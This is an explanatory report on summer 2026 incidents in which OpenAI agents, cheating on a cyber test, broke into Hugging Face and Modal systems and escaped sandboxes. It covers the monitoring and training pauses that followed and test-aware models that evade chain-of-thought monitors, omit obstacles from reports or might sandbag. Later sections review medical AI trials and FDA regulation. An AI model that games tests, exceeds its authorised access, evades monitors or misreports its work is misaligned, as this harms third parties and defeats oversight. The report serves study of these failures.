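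According to an early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff noticed nothing for weeks. OpenAI's own account is arguably worse. One team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the damaged software and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents again had access to both the notes and the internet.

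Some of the OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test searched for the answers on other companies' machines. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company admitted that its models were responsible. The known harm was to companies' systems and data.

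As far as the records show, the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the hidden text they needed, but some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how a model had obtained the text. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

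Some agents went beyond cheating and abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One stopped after writing that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The same model could therefore behave well or badly depending on which messages it had read, so it is hard to call the model itself safe or unsafe.

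OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved those monitors after learning what to look for.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cyber tests and found three in which Claude models had reached real systems on the internet, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. Network isolation had been wrongly configured in tests with outside partners, and the two companies affected noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. An ordinary safety test with a few hundred trials would probably miss something that happens about once in 47,000 runs, but a developer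 that runs millions of tasks should expect to see it.

### The first pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

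OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial amount that a careless competitor could save.

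Sam Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

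### Models that recognise a test

After the break-in, OpenAI built a propensity test based on it. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra never did and calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

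A test that finds no faults is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it can miss rare ones by chance. A model that misbehaves on average once in 100 trials still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a fault. More trials would reduce that chance, but they would not help with models' increasing ability to detect when someone is testing them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would cheat in ordinary use, and that a set of tests would catch such a model 90% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to 2.4%. Now suppose the model recognises the tests 90% of the time and behaves well when it does. The tests would catch it only 9% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 18.5%. Running more tests would barely help if the model recognised those too.

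Apollo Research, which tested Astra, wrote that because the model so often showed awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The AI news outlet Transformer, which quotes this, also quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to hide its abilities by secretly underperforming, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

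OpenAI's November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as showing that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

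Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always recognise when they are in a test. The card does not establish that, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, since they would need to observe it when it does not suspect a test. Records of real use are the obvious place to look. In July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how limited use of a new model inside the company had revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

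Tests can justify stopping a release better than they can justify allowing one, because a model that misbehaves even when it may detect that it is being tested has a real fault. In September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A model that behaves better than its predecessors may not be less dangerous overall. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of destructive actions in one set of tests fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations of models. Anthropic still thought Mythos Preview posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier model. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and people are likely to trust it with more important work.

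### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached a public chatbot on the internet. Its task was to search a stored copy of the web, and it should have had no live connection. OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. The public could still use ChatGPT during the pause, according to 北京商报.

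This incident was milder than July's, and OpenAI handled it much better. Its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. In the earlier case, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to shut the agents down. However, the September training run penalised attempts to escape, according to 北京商报, and the agent got out anyway. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment training.

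OpenAI's written safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring caught it, which is a good reason to have several layers of protection. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by late October the company had decided to train frontier models without any internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

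### Misuse, oversight and extinction

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign organisations wrote to the US Senate that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts showed that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to ...". The evidence supports the claim of catastrophic risk much better than the claim of existential risk.

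The evidence for cyber misuse is quite direct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, but a criminal could use a similar model to attack a hospital. Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences, so the break-in partly answers the complaint that tests use undefended networks. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable. But no test measures how many people such an attack would kill, and sceptics rightly note that GPT-5.5, which nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, did not cause a cyber catastrophe when OpenAI released it. The evidence that novices could use AI to cause a biological catastrophe is weaker, and it will stay uncertain until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models.

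The incidents also show that developers' oversight can fail. Two of the industry's richest and most safety-conscious companies did not know for some time what their own agents were doing, and in several cases the victims did not know either.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. In Carlsmith's argument, they bear mainly on the third premise, that systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that merely look good enough to use. Agents that gathered passwords for no immediate purpose are a small example of what he described, and a reader who gave that premise 40% in 2021 has reason to raise that estimate. The superforecasters objected mainly to the fifth premise, that such failures would grow until humanity permanently lost control. The incidents provide little evidence about that, since the agents were seeking test answers,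 got in one another's way, and stopped when OpenAI shut the runs down.

The incidents are a stronger argument for supervising developers than for banning their work. Supervision would have to begin during training and testing, because all of the incidents happened then and a licence for public release would not cover those stages. The companies themselves decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

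## What clinical trials show about AI in healthcare

In the laboratory trial on making a virus, most novices failed even with leading AI models to advise them. Similarly, a medical AI model can match doctors on written tests without improving patients' health, because a correct answer helps a patient only if several other things also go right.

### From exam scores to patients' health

Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have agreed answers, but a real patient may never mention the symptom that matters. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time once it has the facts, patients supply those facts 60% of the time, and they follow good advice 70% of the time. About 40% of patients would then receive good advice and follow it (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70). A model that always gave the right advice once it had the facts would raise that only to 42%. Following good advice may also make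 no difference to a patient's health, since many minor illnesses clear up on their own.

A randomised trial can measure the result of this whole chain. Researchers randomly choose who gets the AI and then compare the two groups' outcomes. If they instead compared clinics that had bought AI with clinics that hadn't, the first group might do better because it had more money or healthier patients. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways the researchers didn't measure.

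Researchers still have to choose what to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that death rates have obvious clinical meaning but depend on many things besides the software. Whether a doctor picked the right drug is easier to trace to the software, but the right choice does not guarantee better health.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether AI software that reads mammograms could pick out the scans that needed only one radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers between April 2021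 and December 2022.

The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. It is an image classifier, not a language model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how Transpara sent scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

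| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. An earlier safety check on the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference in detection, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. This difference could have been due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that at that stage the clinics had called back 2.2% of women in the AI group for more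 tests and 2.0% in the other group.

Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and treating them only does harm, so finding more cancers is not always good. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at one screening and found before the next. Women in Sweden are usually screened every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. With AI, the observed rate was 12% lower, and the plausible range was from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the AI met the researchers' standard, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers.

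With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced in that time. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that were worth catching early, and others may have been harmless. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the trial compared cancers found and missed, not deaths. The evidence that AI saves radiologists' time is stronger.

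### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

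*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the first large study, which OpenAI paid for and helped analyse. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors then read the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing who had used AI. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

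The software also did little at first. In the opening weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether the officer could see the warnings or the software only logged them. Penda then coached its staff and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. The software reduced treatment errors by 4% before the coaching and 13% after it, although Penda had also made the software faster in the meantime.

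Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda did not get an answer from about 60% of patients. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

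A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a formal randomised trial with health as its main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

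The clinics contributed very uneven numbers to the two groups, with the largest supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The AI cost about four US cents per patient, less than the patients saved on antibiotics.

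Experts again preferred the notes that officers wrote with AI, and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases.

Better notes did not bring clearly better health, possibly because treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and because officers often set the advice aside. The notes may also have improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patient,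 and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the AI had improved care in 95% of cases. The doctors who had met the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. But academic doctors who read only the written records of 59 selected patients judged the share of faulty plans to be about 16 percentage points lower after the AI's advice. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term danger of high blood pressure better, as Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, regulators should be wary of a study that judges care only by written records, as the first Penda study mostly did.

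### Members of the public and chatbots

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to catch its mistakes or their own. A trial led by the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested how well people use chatbots on their own. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Nearly 1,300 volunteers read scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any other method they chose, usually a search engine.

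When given the medical scenarios directly, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action about 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Volunteers using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users.

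The university's summary, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), gives three reasons for the gap. Users often didn't know which facts the model needed. Small changes in wording produced very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell them apart. In a scenario about a brain haemorrhage, one volunteer described "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised urgent care. Another described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal for a real patient.

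The volunteers were not ill. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone reading a scenario, and have more reason to persist, but they may also be frightened or confused. The trial therefore gives only a rough idea of how often chatbots mislead sick people. It gives much better evidence that testing a model alone can overstate how much the model will help its users.

### Newer trials of generative AI

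One possible remedy is to have the software lead the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of instructing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Patients with upcoming appointments used either a version with minimal instructions or a structured one that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey, 74% felt well prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57% after the minimal one. Clinicians also judged the structured version's preparation more complete.

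Tan and colleagues, who all work at Google, did not measure patients' health. The clinicians' ratings also were not significantly related to the patients' ratings, so patients' feeling well prepared did not indicate that the advice was good.

Another Google system, AMIE, asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 patients who had urgent but non-emergency appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No doctor had to stop a conversation, which is encouraging, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

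AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent reviewers rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's staff, but the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, and the staff had received AMIE's transcript before seeing the patient, so the results do not show how AMIE compares with clinicians working without it.

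The ASSIST-HF SIRIO trial came closer to handing treatment over to AI. It randomly assigned 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure to usual care from doctors and nurses or to care guided by a generative AI assistant. Non-medical staff ran the assistant with minimal remote supervision from doctors. Navarese and colleagues (2026) report that after 12 weeks the AI group was closer to the recommended drug treatment, had lower blood levels of a marker of heart strain, and had fewer hospital admissions.

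This is the most promising result here for software like the insulin app UpDoc, because it involves treatment decisions and patients' health. But 60 patients is a very small sample, and those in the AI group had contact with staff every two weeks, which may itself have helped. Bareeqa and Humayun (2026) object in *Generative AI-Powered Virtual Assistant for Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Optimization* that the researchers published no accuracy figures for the system before using it on patients.

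Software can replace human guidance more easily where a mistake does less damage, and poor advice about exercise is usually less dangerous than a wrong dose of insulin. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes a phase III trial of an app that coaches people at risk of diabetes. Those using the app met official targets for reducing their risk about as often as people in programmes with human coaches.

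### Who acts on the output

PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) sorts clinical AI into four levels, from tools that assist a clinician to fully autonomous systems, and finds that most commercial products are in the lower two. The level matters partly because it determines who could catch a mistake.

| Study | Software | Who acts on the output | Who could catch a mistake |
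|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Transpara 1.7.0 | Radiologist | The radiologist, who reads every scan |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clinical officer | The officer, who examines the patient |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AMIE, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Patient and clinician | A doctor watching live, then the clinician at the appointment |
| Navarese and colleagues | Generative AI assistant | Non-medical staff | A doctor supervising remotely |
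| Oxford trial | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Member of the public | Only the user |

GPT-4o appears in two rows with very different results. In Kenya, it worked from notes by someone who had examined the patient, its instructions included local treatment guidelines, and an officer could overrule it. Reviewers linked no serious harm to it. In the Oxford trial, it worked only from what volunteers typed, and a change in wording led it to give dangerous reassurance instead of urgent advice. The two versions of GPT-4o were some months apart, but the difference in how it was used seems to explain the results much better than the difference in software.

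The same applies to Transpara. In MASAI, when the software wrongly scored a scan with cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist read it instead of two. In other studies, two radiologists read every scan, and AI served as a third reader that could only send extra scans for discussion. If the software misses a cancer under this design, the patient is no worse off than in ordinary screening, but the radiologists save no time.

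A human check on AI is useful only if the person can tell good advice from bad. A specialist reading a scan has her own trained opinion to compare with the AI's. The health workers in Kano followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Removing the human would not have helped there, because the AI's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. However, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, a JAMA article of August 2026 says AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors at five basic cognitive tasks, whether or not the doctors use AI.

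### Rare harms, updates and other settings

Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose AI Consult seriously injured one patient in 10,000. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so using the tool at every visit would injure about 40 people annually. But there would be only a 37% chance of finding any such injury among the 4,693 patients in the AI group of the trial's main analysis, and a single case might look like bad luck. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. They warn against treating their result as proof that care with the tool is equally safe.

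Software also changes faster than researchers can test it. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. Newer models outperform GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and Gemini 2.5, so these trials do not show the limits of current AI. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the Oxford models already identified 95% of the conditions when they had the full facts, but a more capable model might ask better questions or give clearer warnings. An update can also make a product worse, for example by producing so many warnings that clinicians stop reading them, a problem Penda had while developing AI Consult.

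Results may not carry over to other places or patients. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists, so its result does not directly apply where one radiologist reads each scan. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and coached them to use the tool. A clinic with weaker care might gain more because it has more errors to correct, or less because nobody makes sure that staff respond to the warnings. The AMIE study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. Tan and colleagues' study analysed 802 of the 5,960 people who agreed to take part.

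Short trials can also miss slow changes in the people who use the software. Agweyu and colleagues, who followed patients for 14 days, raise the possibility that years of relying on AI could erode clinicians' skills. Korom and colleagues saw signs of the opposite over 11 weeks, as officers with the tool began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off its first warnings. Neither study lasted long enough to show how those officers would perform after several years with the tool, or if it stopped working.

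## Medical AI in use and how governments supervise it

Records of medical products in use can reveal harms that trials miss because they are rare or slow to appear. These records are most complete for products that a regulator has reviewed, because their makers have to register them and report serious problems. Much of the AI that doctors and patients use has never been reviewed, and far less is known about it.

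### Routes to the American market

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States normally takes one of three routes through the FDA. The counts in the last column are from September 2026 and come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

| Route | Type of product | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 |
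| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

In the 510(k) route, the maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and compares its product with it. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety. UpDoc's maker got clearance for its insulin app this way. The method is weak because the predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, and perhaps nobody in the chain ever tested a product on patients.

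The De Novo route is for products with no suitable predicate. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A device that succeeds can then serve as a predicate for others, so many imitators may reach the market by relying on one company's evidence. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in the highest-risk class, and the maker cannot sell it without full approval or a better application.

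The FDA lists 1,614 AI medical devices, of which 96% came through the 510(k) route and 1,230 are for radiology. According to MedTech Dive, the agency authorised more than 330 in 2025, the most in any year, and does not consider its list exhaustive. Mesko writes that none of the listed devices uses generative AI, which seems to conflict with UpDoc's advertising.

Few of these products have evidence that they improve health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device authorised by early December 2025. They found registered trials for 34, and only 3 of those measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the rest measured accuracy. The count is probably too low, because they found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which would miss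 a trial that began after clearance. But even ten times as many outcome trials would cover only about 2% of the devices.

Software also changes after it goes on sale, and the FDA acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive" AI. A significant change can require a new review, but a maker can now avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

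For example, the maker of an insulin app might plan to retrain its speech recognition every six months, and to release each new version only if it misheard fewer than 1 in 10,000 blood sugar readings in a fixed test. Patients would get each improvement sooner, but the FDA would rely on the company to run the test honestly and on the test to resemble real conversations. Such a plan is harder to write for a product built on someone else's language model, because the product's maker may not know how that model's next version will behave differently.

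### Software that escapes review

In 2016 Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or patterns and signals such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
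3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
4. It explains the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on them.

A tool like Penda's AI Consult could plausibly meet all four. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) keeps the agency's existing policies for device software meant for patients or their carers, so software that gives the same advice directly to a patient could not meet them all.

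The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products that the law counts as devices, a practice called enforcement discretion. It does not expect their makers to apply for review or to register, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that wellness software falls under enforcement discretion if it links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of a chronic disease, but is not a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle without referring to disease.

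In January 2026 the FDA widened both exemptions without first asking for public comment. Its previous guidance on decision support had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The agency now intends not to enforce its rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also dropped a statement that software giving a patient's risk score for a disease always counts as a device. Makers can now explain their software's methods in less detail, which protects trade secrets but gives doctors less information to check.

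The new boundaries are sometimes unclear. In one of the FDA's examples, software can go on sale without review if it predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would need review if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody has said where the cutoff lies between these two cases. They were describing the 6 January version, which the FDA replaced on 29 January.

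The change for wellness products is larger. In 2025 the FDA warned the wearables company WHOOP that a feature estimating blood pressure was a medical device, whatever the company said it was for. Under the new guidance, a wearable can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if it does so from outside the body, makes no claim about disease and doesn't guide treatment. It can suggest seeing a doctor but can't label the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

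According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many of the existing policies on decision support remain. That describes the rules fairly, and the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion at any time. But it would need a reason to, and it is least likely to hear about failures in products that nobody has to register. The list of 1,614 devices is therefore a poor measure of how much AI American medicine uses.

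### Recalls of AI devices

A maker that finds a fault in a device after release may have to recall it. In the US, a recall can mean either correcting the device where it is or taking it back. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The fault was a diagnostic or measurement error in 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

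Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so someone is more likely to notice a fault. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures.

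A later study weakens the link with clinical evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. At first sight the pattern is the same:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
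| No information about one | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The last two rows suggest another explanation. Makers recalled products that included a machine far more often than software alone, and a machine has parts that can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. When Ren and colleagues accounted for this and other differences, devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with one, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. That range is compatible with a large effect or with none, but they present missing evidence as one of the most significant factors.

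Neither study can show that better testing before sale would have prevented recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also write better software or choose easier tasks. A recall also requires somebody to find the fault and act on it, so a product that nobody monitors will have no recalls. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that makers had fixed in ordinary software updates without declaring a recall.

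Ren and colleagues found that devices with reports of users not operating them as the maker expected were recalled at about three times the rate of devices without such reports, though the uncertainty range just includes no difference. This may be their most useful finding for regulators, because testing the software alone before sale would not reveal that kind of problem.

### The sepsis model

A hospital, rather than a regulator, exposed the failure of one widely used tool. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offered its customers a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked and the FDA had not reviewed it.

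*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers chose an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

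Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model, changing its definition of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. The figures from 2021 therefore do not describe the current product. Since 2022 the FDA has also treated alarms for time-critical conditions as devices in its guidance, so a company launching such a tool today would find it harder to argue that it was exempt.

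The study measured whether the model detected sepsis, and did not compare patients treated with and without the model. It therefore cannot show that the model caused any deaths, or that hospitals would have done better without it, since even a poor alarm might help a few patients busy staff had overlooked. The study does show that a product can spread through hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside the company publishes a serious test of it. The test needed only existing records, so a regulator could have required one from each large customer at modest cost.

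### Doctors' skill after AI arrives

An AI tool can also do harm by changing the people who use it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the date of each examination determined whether they used it.

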